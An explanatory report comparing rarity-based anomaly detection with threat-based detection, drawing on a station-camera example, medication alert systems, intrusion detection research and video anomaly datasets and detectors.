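| Event | Expected harm per event | Rank by rarity | Rank by probability of harm | Rank by expected harm |
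|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unattended bag | 25 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| Fight | 9.3 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Close contact in a crowd | 0.005 | 6 | 2 | 3 |
| Running | 0.0005 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Person in costume | 0 | 1 | Joint 5 | Joint 5 |
| Wheelchair reversing on a ramp | 0 | 3 | Joint 5 | Joint 5 |

Unattended bags move to the top, although 399 of the 400 are harmless. The total severity of all 189 harms is 10,440, and the detector with a threshold of 100 now catches less than 3% of it. If the manager raises the threshold to 500, the detector also flags the bags and raises 500 alerts. It catches only one more harmful event, but that event increases the severity caught to 98% of the total. The same detector can therefore look poor or excellent, depending on the threshold and how the manager weighs the harms.

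The evidence for ranking bags first is weak. Bags outrank fights only if the manager gives a dangerous bag a severity above about 3,700, and no camera can measure severity. The probability is also uncertain because it comes from one dangerous bag among 400. A standard 95% confidence interval for that rate puts the expected harm per bag between about 0.6 and 140, and the lower figure would place bags well below fights. The worst harms usually have the fewest past cases, so their probabilities are the hardest to estimate.

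Expected harm also helps the manager decide which alerts are worth having. A check is worthwhile if the harm it is likely to prevent outweighs the staff time it takes and the annoyance to passengers. Even if a guard could stop every theft by checking, it would take 200 checks of people in close contact to stop one. If the manager rates the staff time and annoyance of each check above 0.005 on the manager's scale, the station is better off not checking, even though these thefts are the most numerous harm on the list.

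### Rarity as a filter for human review

A defender of rarity detectors could accept all of this and argue that a detector only has to reduce a million visits to a number that a person can review for harm. In the station example, the person would have a manageable 100 alerts to review, 28 of them for harmful fights. A rarity detector also needs no list of threats, so it can flag a danger that nobody thought to list. If a ceiling panel came loose and passengers began to walk around the spot beneath it, a rarity detector might react, but a detector built to find fights and unattended bags would not.

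Hospitals have tried using rarity to detect harmful prescriptions. *Better medicine through machine learning* describes MedAware, a commercial system that learns from past records which drugs and doses are likely for a patient with given characteristics, and flags prescriptions that are very improbable for that patient. *The use of artificial intelligence to optimize medication alerts* cites a chart review in which 96 of 126 alerts were clinically valid and 72 had medium or high clinical value.

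MedAware also found problems that written rules had missed. *Partnerships to advance patient safety and address preventable harm* (Bonesteel, Saunders and colleagues, 2026) describes a study at two academic medical centers in Boston, where MedAware generated 10,668 alerts. The existing rule-based system would not have produced 68.2% of them. Of the alerts in a sample that reviewers checked, 79.7% were clinically valid. At Sheba Medical Center in Israel, MedAware produced nearly 100 times fewer alerts than the older rule-based system, and clinicians changed prescriptions in response to a much larger share of them.

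This is good evidence that improbable events can be worth reviewing. But reviewing alerts cannot show how many errors raised no alert. The review of medication alerts includes another model for which researchers did measure missed cases. It was built to identify atypical medication orders, but it found only 26% of them, and only 35% of its alerts were correct.

Human review also improves filters that do not use rarity, so we cannot attribute a filter's success to rarity alone. *Development and assessment of PharmaCheck* describes a hospital tool that screens records for a list of high-risk situations. The tool identified 447 possible cases, and pharmacists considered 90 of them relevant enough to contact the treating physician. Their review raised the share of clinically relevant alerts from 14% to 71%.

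Rarity is probably a better sign of harm in prescriptions than in many other settings. Doctors are trying to avoid harm, so the usual dose for a given patient is usually safe, and a doctor who writes the wrong dose by accident isn't trying to make it look normal. The nearest equivalent on platform 2 is a passenger who faints onto the track. But passengers in general don't choose their movements for safety as doctors choose doses, and a thief has good reason to move like a commuter.

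Even where dangerous events are rare, a reviewer may have to sort through many harmless rare events to find them. Pelleg and Moore, in *Active Learning for Anomaly and Rare-Category Detection*, give the example of an astronomer searching images of the sky. Current theories explain 99.9% of the objects. Of the remaining 0.1%, 99% are "boring anomalies" such as satellite trails and sensor faults, so the astronomer has to look at about 100 anomalies to find one worth studying.

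In Pelleg and Moore's method, an expert sorts a few objects into categories in each round, and the software uses the answers to update its model and select new objects to show. Selecting the least probable objects often worked badly. In one demonstration, 100 points formed a small circle among 2,000 points in the shape of an X. The software kept selecting the tips of the X, because the circle lay in a region that was not especially sparse. Pelleg and Moore did better by dividing the data into groups and selecting the objects that fitted worst within each group. On a catalogue of 1.4 million sky objects, an expert would have had to label only 250 before seeing a member of the smallest class, which had 24 members.

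If a guard at the station similarly marked costumes and reversing wheelchairs as harmless, the queue would shrink from 100 alerts to 30, of which 28 would be harmful. But the improvement would come from the guard's knowledge of harm, which the detector would then use alongside rarity. The feedback also wouldn't help detect the thefts, because the guard can only label events that reach the queue.

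El-Yaniv and Nisenson consider a deliberate offender who knows the detector's rule and can imitate any event. If the rule is fixed, the offender can choose an event that the detector never flags. The best defence against such an offender is to ignore rarity and flag events at random. A detector that flags 1% of events at random catches 1% of threats, whatever form they take. At a station, this would amount to random spot checks, which catch few thieves but can't be avoided by learning how the detector works.

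## What did computer security learn from treating the abnormal as malicious?

Computer security researchers have looked for attacks among unusual events since the 1980s, and they have argued about whether this works since at least 2006. They call the task intrusion detection, where an intrusion is an unauthorized use of a computer, such as logging in with a stolen password. *Ruling the Unruly* (2025), a paper on detection rules, divides the methods into two kinds. Misuse detection starts from a threat definition because it compares activity with known malicious behavior, often recorded as patterns called signatures. Anomaly detection starts from a rarity definition because it compares activity with a baseline of normal behavior.

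### Denning's premise

Anomaly detection in security goes back to the computer scientist Dorothy Denning. In *An Intrusion-Detection Model* (1987), she wrote that "exploitation of a system's vulnerabilities involves abnormal use of the system" and concluded that abnormal patterns of use could reveal security violations.

Denning had in mind a single computer that several people shared, each with their own account. The computer records what each user does, and the detector uses the records to build a statistical profile of that user's habits. An accountant might log in at nine, open the same few files and rarely mistype a password. Fifty failed passwords at three in the morning would not fit that profile. On a machine with regular users and only an occasional intruder, an attack would be a plausible explanation for them.

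If every intrusion involves abnormal use, a complete list of abnormal events will contain every intrusion, but it may also contain any number of harmless events. Denning left open whether the method could separate anomalies caused by intrusions from those with other causes, and whether it would detect most intrusions. On platform 2, the man walking backwards is an anomaly with another cause, and the thief is like an intruder whom the method would miss.

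### Nine assumptions

Nineteen years later, in *Challenging the Anomaly Detection Paradigm*, Gates and Taylor (2006) complained that researchers had still not tried to answer Denning's questions. Researchers had instead applied a method designed for one computer to whole networks, almost unchanged. Gates and Taylor identified nine assumptions in this research.

| Subject | Assumptions |
|---|---|
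| The problem | Attacks are anomalous; attacks are rare; anomalous activity is malicious |
| Training data | Attack-free data is available; simulated data is representative; network traffic is static |
| Use | False-alarm rates above 1% are acceptable; "malicious" means the same everywhere; administrators can interpret anomalies |

They list "anomalous" and "rare" separately because they define an anomaly as activity that departs too far from the baseline, for example by more than two standard deviations. A sudden surge in a common kind of traffic would therefore count as an anomaly. They challenge the assumption that attacks are anomalous, arguing that attackers may imitate normal use and that network traffic varies so much that attacks and normal use can be hard to tell apart.

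As evidence on rarity, they give counts of scans and intrusion attempts. Networks constantly receive scans, automated attempts to find computers that will answer. Network researchers call traffic sent to unused addresses "background radiation". On one arbitrarily chosen day at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, 138 outside computers each scanned at least 25,000 of the laboratory's addresses. Together they made about 8 million connection attempts, more than double the number of incoming connections that succeeded. Another group collected logs from over 1,600 sites around the world and estimated that there were about 25 billion intrusion attempts a day across the whole internet.

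In these figures, attacks are common only if scans count as attacks, as Gates and Taylor acknowledge. A scan is like trying door handles along a street, and successful break-ins could still be rare. But an operator who wants to know about scans will not find them by looking for rare traffic. Gates and Taylor even suggest reversing the method so that software picks out the legitimate traffic and analysts study the rest.

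Later researchers added to Denning's premise the assumption that anomalous activity is malicious. The developers of one detector, for example, wrote that connections with high anomaly scores "are most likely to be attacks". Gates and Taylor respond with examples of harmless anomalies. A 1990 study of a university department's network traced its anomalies to a flood of broadcast messages, a computer that would not stop transmitting, a new communication protocol and a graduate student's project. In 2005 another group sorted the anomalies that its method could detect into eight kinds. Four were potentially malicious, including worms and denial-of-service attacks, which overload a computer with requests. The other four were legitimate, such as equipment outages and "flash crowds", when many people visit one website at once. An alert for unusual traffic therefore does not establish the cause.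 These categories do not show what share of alerts were attacks, since one kind may be far more frequent than another.

### Who decides what is malicious

Gates and Taylor define "anomalous" but decline to define "malicious", because they consider its meaning subjective and often specific to a site. Their example is peer-to-peer file sharing, in which computers exchange files directly. A military site that forbids it might treat any file sharing as malicious, while a university might treat it as normal. The traffic could be identical and equally frequent at both, yet a detector that suited the military site would produce many false alarms at the university.

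Sites also differ in their priorities. One organization may want to block every scan, while another may regard scans as a nuisance not worth recording. People at each site decide which activity matters, and software cannot infer their decision from traffic data alone.

Breaking a site's policy does not always cause harm, just as a bicycle on a sidewalk usually hurts no one. A site may forbid file sharing because some exchanges would leak confidential documents. In this debate, "malicious" therefore covers both acts that do damage and acts that a site has banned because they might.

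### Tests without harmless anomalies

Published tests often failed to expose how much abnormal and malicious activity differ, and Gates and Taylor's criticism of the test data helps explain why. Real traffic contains attacks that nobody has labelled, so many researchers used a simulated collection that MIT's Lincoln Laboratory produced in 1998 and 1999. It had a documented lack of anomalies that were not attacks, so a detector tested on it can treat everything unusual as an attack and seldom be wrong.

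With a limit of 10 false alarms a day, LERAD, a detector that learns rules from network traffic, detected 64% of attacks in simulated data and 40% in traffic from its developers' own university. The university figure is based on a small number of known attacks, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

Researchers also accepted error rates that would overwhelm an operator. In one test on the simulated data, a detector found 99% of attacks with a false-alarm rate of 4%. On a network with a million harmless events a day, that rate would produce 40,000 false alarms. Gates and Taylor doubt that administrators, who already deal with known threats, have the time or skill to investigate unexplained anomalies.

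### Why learning systems find the familiar more easily

In *Outside the Closed World* (2010), Robin Sommer and Vern Paxson set out to explain why network operators rarely used detectors based on machine learning, even though researchers had published many of them and the same techniques had succeeded elsewhere.

Sommer and Paxson begin by explaining that those successful systems all look for similarity to examples they already have. An online shop recommends products by finding items that customers tend to buy together, and a spam filter learns from large numbers of both unwanted and ordinary messages. They point out that a shop using anomaly detection would search for items that customers do not usually buy together. There are an enormous number of such pairs, and most mean nothing.

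A detector trained only on normal traffic must treat anything unlike its examples as abnormal. This closed-world assumption would be safe if the examples covered every kind of normal behavior, but networks keep producing new kinds. Sommer and Paxson concluded that machine learning is better suited to finding variations of known attacks than to finding entirely new ones, contrary to the usual argument for anomaly detection.

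They also described a "semantic gap" between a detector's output and what an operator needs to know. The detector reports that some activity differs from the baseline, but the operator has to decide whether it is an attack and what to do about it. That decision depends partly on the local policies that Gates and Taylor had discussed. Better statistics can make the detector more accurate at finding differences without helping the operator decide.

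Sommer and Paxson advised researchers to choose a narrow target, state which attacks the detector should find, and explain why the chosen features should distinguish those attacks from other activity. Gates and Taylor had given much the same advice four years earlier. Sommer and Paxson did not advise researchers to abandon machine learning.

### A better measure of rarity

Ferragut, Laska and Bridges (2012) wanted to repair anomaly detection by separating it from the search for attacks. In *A new, principled approach to anomaly detection*, they wrote that other researchers often treat an anomaly and a malicious event as the same thing. They argued that those researchers had therefore invented scores case by case, which made it very hard to compare two models or control how many alerts an operator receives.

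Their remedy is a score that measures only rarity. Ferragut, Laska and Bridges (2016), in *Detection of anomalous events*, a patent, define it as

A(x) = −log₂ P(f(X) ≤ f(x)),

where f gives the probability or density of each possible event, x is the event observed and X is an event drawn at random from f. To calculate it, we add up the probabilities of all events that are no more likely than x, then count how many times we would have to halve 1 to reach that total. Suppose passengers leave platform 2 by four exits, used by 90%, 7%, 2% and 1% of them. For someone who takes the exit used by 2%, the total is 2% + 1% = 3%, and the score is about 5.1.

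The score accounts for the number of possible events. If 2,000 outcomes are equally likely, each has a probability of 0.0005, and a rule that flags anything below 0.001 would flag all of them. Under the new definition, each outcome scores 0 because none is less likely than the rest. The probability that an event from f scores k or more is at most 2⁻ᵏ, whatever the shape of f. An operator with a million events can set the threshold at 20 and expect at most about one false alert, provided that f is correct.

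A "false alert" here is an event that came from the same source as the training data but still exceeded the threshold, whether or not it was harmful. Ferragut and colleagues illustrate this with 40 hours of firewall records. The highest-scoring traffic, between the firewall and a log server, was odd mainly because it stopped after 15 minutes. The next was an attack on a DNS server, which translates website names into addresses, and the third was normal traffic between DNS servers. The score also ranks continuous measurements by density, so measuring crossing time instead of speed can still reorder the events. The score controls how many alerts an operator receives but doesn't determine which events deserve one.

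Rarity proved easier to specify than maliciousness. The patent's abstract describes scoring events for both anomalousness and maliciousness, but all 30 of its legal claims concern the anomaly score.

### Replies to the critics

*ToLeRating UR-STD* (2010) responds directly to Gates and Taylor. It accepts that anomalous behavior is not malicious and proposes looking for additional features that malicious behavior cannot occur without, by analogy with viruses and bacteria. If researchers found such features, they could detect threats with little need for rarity. The file-sharing example suggests that no set of features would work everywhere, because the same traffic can be malicious at one site and normal at another.

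A stronger reply is that defenders have no complete list of attacks to look for. Rimmer, Nadeem and colleagues (2022), in *Open-World Network Intrusion Detection*, call anomaly detection "particularly promising" because it needs no signatures and so can discover new kinds of attack. Their disagreement with Sommer and Paxson is about whether new attacks look different in the features that a detector measures. If they don't, anomaly detection will miss them even though it needs no signatures.

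When a detector targets a narrow enough kind of attack, its developers can sometimes explain why the attack should look different from normal activity. Some attacks on websites place computer code where the site expects ordinary text, such as a name. The code contains characters that rarely appear in names. Rimmer and colleagues report that the monitoring tool Zeek has detected such attacks by inspecting the text of requests. An unusual character is good evidence of an attack here because people know what belongs in the field and why an attacker would put something else there. No similar explanation links an unusually busy hour on the whole network to an attack.

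### Security detectors today

Many security researchers now explicitly distinguish abnormal behavior from malicious behavior. *Should I Raise The Red Flag?* (2019), a survey, warns that accurate anomaly detection does not guarantee reliable detection of malicious activity. *Dynamically Modelling Heterogeneous Higher-Order Interactions for Malicious Behavior Detection in Event Logs* (2021) lists as a flaw of its own method that it "actually detects unusual rather than malicious behavior". But the older habit of equating the two persists. *IDSForge* (2026) describes anomaly-based systems as ones that model harmless traffic and "flag deviations as attacks", and attributes their high false-positive rates to their opaque boundaries.

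Security teams have moved towards using anomaly scores to decide what people look at first. *Setting the threshold for high throughput detectors* (2017) described cyber defence as relying mainly on signature-based detectors and secondarily on investigation by analysts. According to *Constraint-Aware Evaluation of Reinforcement Learning and Unsupervised Anomaly Detection for Security Operations* (2026), there are now consistently more alerts than analysts can handle, and security teams increasingly use machine learning to choose which ones a person should review. It evaluates detectors by the share of reviewed alerts that prove harmless. In *GESR*, Xu et al. (2026) argue that analysts need a short list of suspicious computers more than a detector with the best average accuracy.

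Some designs add a separate stage to judge harm. In *ProvAgent* (2026), an AI agent compares each alert with similar harmless activity and is instructed not to call something an anomaly because of a mismatch alone. *Detecting Security Threats from Logon Data* (Ghantasala, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2026) describes a system developed at the bank Wells Fargo. A model scores logins by how unusual they are. Experts then examine the outliers and write rules that label the type of threat, and a classifier learns from the labeled examples.

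Their test shows how much work the detector leaves for the later stages. They used login records from Los Alamos National Laboratory that include the activity of a "red team", people hired to attack the network as an exercise. The detector raised about 152 alerts over 16 days, and seven were for users whose accounts the red team had used that day, out of 60 such cases. Its AUC was 0.73, against 0.76 for counting how many new computers each user had connected to. When they passed the seven correct alerts to the classifier, it labelled six as expected activity.

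Ghantasala and colleagues also inserted five types of artificial events into the records and measured how well the anomaly score separated each type from ordinary activity.

| Inserted activity | Attack? | AUC of the anomaly score |
|---|---|---|
| Misconfigured service that keeps failing to log in | No | 0.99 |
| Rapid password guessing | Yes | 0.97 |
| Exploring many unfamiliar computers | Yes | 0.97 |
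| Use of someone else's credentials | Yes | 0.70 |
| Slow, occasional access | Yes | 0.64 |

A fault looked the most anomalous, and the two quietest attacks looked the least. The exact figures depend on how conspicuous the researchers made each type of event, but the order fits what Gates and Taylor described twenty years earlier.

Ranking by rarity can even place harmless entries above attacks across a whole set of recordings. *Beyond Heavy Log Curation* (2026) trains a language model on harmless log entries and scores new entries by how poorly the model predicts them. On one of ten sets of recordings, the AUC was about 0.25, meaning that harmless entries tended to score higher than attacks, apparently because that set contained many harmless patterns found nowhere else. The paper reverses the score for this set and reports an AUC of 0.75, but an operator would not know to do this without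 already knowing which entries were attacks. The reversal raises the average over the ten sets from 0.88 to the reported 0.93.

In *GRASP*, Buchta, Kleiner and colleagues (2026) object to reports that recent "anomaly" detectors found attacks almost perfectly and raised hardly any other alerts, on recordings in which normal behavior had also changed. That is a success if "anomalous" means threatening, but if it means rare, the detectors missed the harmless changes. Buchta and colleagues traced up to 92% of their own detector's supposed false positives to anomalous behavior missing from the attack documentation. Whether those alerts were errors depends on which definition the test was meant to apply.

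### What carries over to cameras

The distinction between unusual and malicious applies to video in much the same way, and so does the role of policy. Someone asleep on a station bench at two in the morning may be breaking the rules if the station closes at midnight, or waiting for a connection if it stays open. Video test data can also have the same weakness as the security data. If the footage contained no harmless oddities, such as the man walking backwards, a rarity detector would seem better at finding dangerous behavior than it is.

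The evidence that attacks on computers are common applies less well to video surveillance. One program can scan thousands of computers in minutes, whereas a thief can rob only one person at a time. Few journeys through a station involve harm, and a rarity detector misses theft only because the visible features of theft are common.

Denning's profiles are also harder to build from a camera. A computer system records which account is in use, so it can compare the accountant's activity with the same accountant's past activity. A platform camera mostly records people it cannot identify, so the baseline has to describe the place or the crowd, and behavior that is unusual for one person may be normal for the crowd.

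The semantic gap is probably narrower for video, at least for some events. A guard who opens the clip of the man walking backwards can see within seconds that he is filming a child. A network analyst who sees a high anomaly score for an unfamiliar connection may have to reconstruct what two machines were doing and why. Video loses this advantage in the case of the theft, because the clip may show only two passengers standing close together.

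Finally, "malicious" implies an attacker, while a threat-based definition for a station also covers accidents. A passenger who faints onto the track is not trying to escape notice, so the argument about imitation does not apply. There is also good reason to expect that a person lying on the rails is in danger, much as there is to distrust computer code in a field meant for a name.

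## What have video researchers labelled as anomalous, and do the two kinds of detector agree?

Researchers who publish test videos have to label which parts are anomalous. A detector's AUC on those videos measures how well its scores agree with the labels. We can therefore read the labels as working definitions of "anomalous".

### Collections that label what is unusual

The UCSD Pedestrian dataset contains video from two fixed cameras above campus walkways in San Diego. Ramachandra, Jones and Vatsavai (2020) explain in *A Survey of Single-Scene Video Anomaly Detection* that anything other than a pedestrian counts as anomalous there, as does unusual movement by pedestrians. The labels cover cyclists, skaters, carts, people walking across the walkway and a wheelchair, none of which is a threat in itself.

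Liu, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Generalized Video Anomaly Event Detection*, call this definition "seemingly odd" and trace it to training detectors only on normal video, so that anything missing from that video counts as anomalous. In the UCSD collection, a cyclist is an anomaly because the training video contains no cyclists.

The Avenue collection has 47 anomalous events, filmed by one camera facing a building with walkways beside it. Most are staged. People throw papers or a bag into the air, a child skips past, someone walks in the wrong direction, and a bag lies on the grass. Of these, a security guard would probably care only about the abandoned bag. In the older Subway collection, people who jump over the turnstiles and a janitor who cleans the walls are both labelled anomalous.

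Ramachandra and Jones, in *Street Scene*, wrote down what counts as normal. They filmed a two-lane city street during two summers and chose training video that met a list of conditions. Pedestrians walk, jog or push a stroller in one direction along the sidewalk, or get in and out of their cars. Cars park legally and keep to their lanes, and cyclists ride the right way along the bicycle lane. Most departures from this list are anomalies, and the test video contains 205 of them:

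| Type of event | Number |
|---|---|
| Jaywalking | 61 |
| Cyclist outside the bicycle lane | 42 |
| Loitering | 36 |
| Dog on the sidewalk | 11 |
| Car outside its lane | 10 |
| Worker in the bushes | 8 |
| Cyclist on the sidewalk | 7 |
| Pedestrian turns back | 6 |
| Illegally parked car | 5 |
| Eight other types, such as sitting on a bench | 19 |

About 130 of the 205 events involve someone using the road in a way that traffic rules often restrict. Most of the others, such as walking a dog, break no obvious rule. None of the 17 types is a theft, an assault or a collision.

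These labels depend less on frequency than the word "anomaly" suggests. Someone jaywalks about every 2 minutes and 40 seconds in the test video, which lasts about 2.7 hours. That may not be the usual rate on this street, because researchers can choose test sequences for the anomalies they contain. But the training video has no jaywalking because Ramachandra and Jones selected sequences without it. They decided what counted as normal themselves instead of estimating it from recordings. They also accept that how different an event must be to count as anomalous "really depends on the target application".

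In *A Day on Campus*, Mantini, Li and Shah based their labels on a count. They started from Edgeworth's definition of discordant observations and recorded a campus walkway for 24 hours. They estimated that 31,675 people walked past, and they labelled 721 other events, of 25 types, as low-frequency. These events made up 2.2% of the total and included 196 bicycle rides, 141 people walking on the grass, 38 conversations, ten dog walks and one person smoking.

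Mantini and colleagues propose that less probable events are more anomalous. But they concede that a very improbable event is not necessarily more significant for surveillance, and they prefer the term "low-frequency events" to "anomalous events". Their scoring method gives rare events more weight, so a detector scores more for finding a dog walker than for finding a cyclist. It gives an abandoned bag the same weight as someone carrying balloons, because each appeared twice in the day's footage.

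The counts by Mantini and colleagues depend on how annotators name events. A person handing out leaflets is only standing or walking in any single frame, but the researchers count the whole action as a separate, much rarer event. By that rule, an annotator who noticed the theft on platform 2 would label it as rare, even though the measured movements are ordinary.

### A collection that labels crimes and accidents

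*Real-world Anomaly Detection in Surveillance Videos* (Sultani, Chen and Shah, 2018) introduced UCF-Crime, a dataset whose definition of an anomaly is close to a threat definition. It contains 1,900 surveillance videos, half normal and half showing at least one of 13 kinds of event: abuse, arrest, arson, assault, burglary, explosion, fighting, road accident, robbery, shooting, shoplifting, stealing and vandalism. Sultani and colleagues chose these events for their "significant impact on public safety" and did not require them to be rare where they were filmed.

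The project page for *Real-world Anomaly Detection in Surveillance Videos* briefly defines each category, and many of the definitions read like those of legal offences. Burglary is entering a building to steal without using force against people, while robbery is taking money by force or threat. In an assault the victim does not fight back, and in a fight two or more people attack one another. A video is normal if no crime occurred in it.

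The list doesn't match harm exactly. It includes arrests, which are responses to suspected crime and may harm nobody, and road accidents, even if no one committed an offence. It doesn't include people collapsing from illness, although the harm may be just as serious.

We can apply three of these labelling rules to the events on platform 2:

| Event | UCSD Pedestrian | A Day on Campus | UCF-Crime |
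|---|---|---|---|
| Commuters walk to the platform | Normal | Normal | Normal |
| A man walks backwards, filming | Anomalous | Anomalous | Normal |
| A passenger faints and falls onto the track | Anomalous | Anomalous | Normal |
| A thief takes a phone in the crowd | Normal | Anomalous, if an annotator notices | Anomalous |

The rarity and threat definitions both count a fall as anomalous, but UCF-Crime has no category for it because it is neither a crime nor a road accident. A list of threats leaves out any harm that its compilers didn't think of or chose not to include.

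### A mixed collection, and how surveys describe the split

Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Advancing Video Anomaly Detection*, complain that there is "no unified and clear definition of anomalies of interest". Their collection, MSAD, has 720 videos from 14 kinds of setting, including roads, malls and parks. They define an anomaly as any event, behavior or object that deviates from the normal or expected pattern. "Expected" could refer to what usually happens or to what ought to happen. Their example, walking on a highway, fits both meanings because it is unusual and dangerous.

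Zhu, Wang and colleagues sort the anomalies in MSAD into 35 types that involve people and 20 that don't. When they compare MSAD with older collections, they count five human-related types for one of the UCSD cameras and 12 for UCF-Crime. The five are activities like cycling and skating, and nearly all of the 12 are crimes. The comparison measures variety, but it counts unusual activities and crimes together, although they are different things an operator might want to find.

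Other surveys do separate them. Liu and colleagues contrast labels like those in the UCSD collection with those used in weakly supervised training, where an anomaly is an event "subjectively perceived as abnormal by humans", such as a theft or a traffic accident. Their examples are threats, but the definition would also cover a man walking backwards, since many people would perceive that as abnormal.

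Zhu, Chen and Sultani (2020), in *Video Anomaly Detection for Smart Surveillance*, prefer to call the first approach novelty detection. They accept that a bicycle is novel to a model that has seen only pedestrians, but argue that it should not generally count as an anomaly for security purposes. Ramachandra, Jones and Vatsavai instead define a video anomaly as an unusual appearance or movement, or a usual one in an unusual place or at an unusual time. Mantini and colleagues mention both definitions and report that researchers have not agreed on one.

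### Definitions inside prompts

Researchers who use vision-language models can state their definition explicitly in the prompt, the text that tells the model what to do, but some prompts combine the two definitions. For example, the yes-or-no question in *A VLM Answer Is Not an Anomaly Score* uses five adjectives, from "anomalous" to "dangerous". The same paper also uses a rating scale on which zero means "completely normal" and the highest rating means "clearly anomalous or dangerous", so a harmless but unusual event and a stabbing could both get the top rating.

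The tests in that paper cannot show how the models interpret "anomalous" on its own. They use UCF-Crime and XD-Violence, a collection of violent scenes from films and online videos. Both label mainly harmful events, so a model could score almost as well without using the word "anomalous".

The models detected some harms better than others. When the score was the probability that the model assigned to "yes", the average AUC over four models in UCF-Crime was 0.99 for both assault and fighting, 0.83 for shoplifting and 0.73 for arson. Shoplifting may be harder to detect because a shoplifter, like the thief on platform 2, has good reason to look like everyone else, but that would not explain the low figure for arson.

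Bekit, Karim and colleagues (2026), in *QVAD*, write a separate definition for each collection. In their system, a vision-language model describes a clip and a language model judges the description. If the language model is not confident that the clip is anomalous, it can ask the first model up to two further questions. The instructions for judging differ a great deal:

| Collection | What the language model should flag |
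|---|---|
| UCF-Crime | Crimes and hazards from a list of 11 types |
| ComplexVAD, filmed at a single scene | Abnormal interactions, such as leaving an object behind or blocking a vehicle |
| UBnormal, made with 3D modelling | Immediate or emerging risks to public safety, including lingering near an entrance |

The first instruction defines anomalies as threats. The second is closer to a rarity definition and tells the model to ignore intent and legality, but its examples of anomalies also include vandalism, theft, assault and arson. The third adds suspicion as a criterion, because it includes lingering, which harms nobody by itself.

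Bekit and colleagues use the same prompt on every collection to get a follow-up question that would clarify "whether criminal activity is occurring". On ComplexVAD, the language model must therefore ignore legality when it judges a clip but ask about crime when it is unsure. The prompts also show that a definition can shift by accident, since the 11 types listed for UCF-Crime leave out burglary and robbery, two of the collection's 13 categories.

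### Testing rarity detectors on crimes

If rare events and threatening events were nearly the same in surveillance video, a detector built for one should do well on labels made for the other. Sultani and colleagues ran an early test of this in 2018 by training two existing normal-only detectors on the 800 normal training videos in UCF-Crime and scoring them on the dataset's crimes and accidents. They also trained two detectors on both normal and anomalous videos.

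| Detector | Training videos | AUC | False alarms on normal videos |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder (2016) | Normal only | 0.506 | 27.2% |
| Dictionary method (2013) | Normal only | 0.655 | 3.1% |
| Simple two-class classifier | Normal and anomalous | 0.500 | Not reported |
| Sultani and colleagues' detector | Normal and anomalous | 0.754 | 1.9% |

The autoencoder, a neural network that compresses video and then tries to rebuild it, performed at chance level. It had learned the normal training videos well, but it gave high anomaly scores to normal activity it had not seen before. The dictionary method, which rebuilds each piece of video from a stock of normal patterns, could rebuild many of the crimes almost as well as the normal footage, so it gave them low scores.

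This is evidence that rarity was a poor guide to threat in UCF-Crime, but two things weaken it. First, the videos come from many cameras, so the normal-only detectors could not learn what was usual at any one place. The test therefore provides little evidence of how a rarity detector would perform after learning from weeks of footage of a single platform.

Second, the simple classifier was trained on examples of the crimes and still did no better than chance, giving almost every test video a very low score. Sultani and colleagues explain that the crimes last only a short time within long videos, so features taken from the whole video are uninformative. Their own detector did better with the same labels because it used multiple instance learning, which works on short segments.

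Sultani and colleagues' detector also made some use of rarity. Because they assumed that anomalies are brief, they added a penalty for giving high scores to many segments of an anomalous video. They also penalized sudden jumps in the score. Together, the two penalties raised the AUC from 0.744 to 0.754.

Training on crimes does not teach a model to recognize harm itself. For example, the detector raised a false alarm when people suddenly gathered in a street to watch a relay race. The crowd was unusual but harmless, like the man walking backwards.

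### Testing threat detectors on the unusual

In *Is Video Anomaly Detection Misframed?*, Mumcu, Jones and colleagues (2026) ran the test in the other direction. They took four recent systems with good published results on UCF-Crime and applied them to Street Scene. Three of them, VADTree, EventVAD and LAVAD, use pretrained models with no further training. The fourth, VERA, uses videos labelled as normal or anomalous to work out which questions to ask a vision-language model. For comparison, Mumcu and colleagues used published results for two detectors that learn from Street Scene's normal video.

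| Detector | Approach | AUC on UCF-Crime | AUC on Street Scene |
|---|---|---|---|
| VADTree | No further training | 0.85 | 0.49 |
| EventVAD | No further training | 0.82 | 0.53 |
| LAVAD | No further training | 0.80 | 0.56 |
| VERA | Weakly supervised | 0.86 | 0.00 |
| Contextual GMM | Normal-only, single-scene | None | 0.67 |
| MLLM-EVAD | Normal-only, single-scene | None | 0.67 |

The three systems without further training fell to roughly chance level. Their order also reversed, with VADTree going from the best of the three on UCF-Crime to the worst on Street Scene, although with only three systems this could be a coincidence.

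VERA gives a yes-or-no answer for each frame, and it called every frame in Street Scene normal. Its AUC of zero therefore does not have the usual meaning, which is that every normal frame received a higher anomaly score than every anomalous one. A detector that ranked frames that way would be extremely informative, because reversing its scores would give a perfect ranking.

All the frames therefore tied. If a tie counts as half, as in the definition of AUC used so far, VERA's AUC is 0.5. *A VLM Answer Is Not an Anomaly Score* shows that when a share T of the pairs of anomalous and normal frames tie, a calculation that takes the tied frames one at a time can raise or lower this AUC by up to T/2, depending on their order. For VERA, T is 1, so the result could be anywhere from 0 to 1. Mumcu and colleagues' figure is the lowest possible value, and the fairer comparison is a fall from 0.86 to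 0.5.

VERA was still useless in practice on Street Scene because it raised no alarms, even though Mumcu and colleagues had included all of Street Scene's anomalous test videos in its training. They conclude that it failed because it could not reason about where things happen in a scene, not because it didn't know the types of anomaly.

The yes-or-no format may also have hidden some of what the underlying model detected. In *A VLM Answer Is Not an Anomaly Score*, four other vision-language models answered "no" to many anomalous segments of UCF-Crime. Among the segments that received a "no", the probability of "yes" was still usually higher for anomalous segments than for normal ones, with an AUC between 0.71 and 0.83. The same may not hold for VERA or for jaywalking, but a blanket "normal" doesn't prove that a model detected nothing.

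The single-scene detectors scored highest, but their AUC of 0.67 is closer to chance than to a perfect ranking and only 0.11 above LAVAD's. The comparison may favor them, because their scores come from their developers' papers, while Mumcu and colleagues ran the other four systems themselves. MLLM-EVAD is earlier work by Mumcu and colleagues, and Jones is one of the two creators of Street Scene.

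Neither single-scene detector has a score on UCF-Crime. Each needs normal video of the place it will watch, which is hard to supply for clips from hundreds of cameras. The table shows that detectors of crimes and accidents do poorly on Street Scene's labels, but it doesn't show how well a modern single-scene detector would detect crimes. The 2018 comparison tested only older methods on crimes, and they had to learn from many places at once.

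The two collections differ in more than their definitions. Street Scene is a wide view of a busy street with many things happening at once, and an anomaly may occupy a small part of the frame. A system could miss a jaywalker because the figure is too small or because the system classifies jaywalking as normal, and either would lower the AUC.

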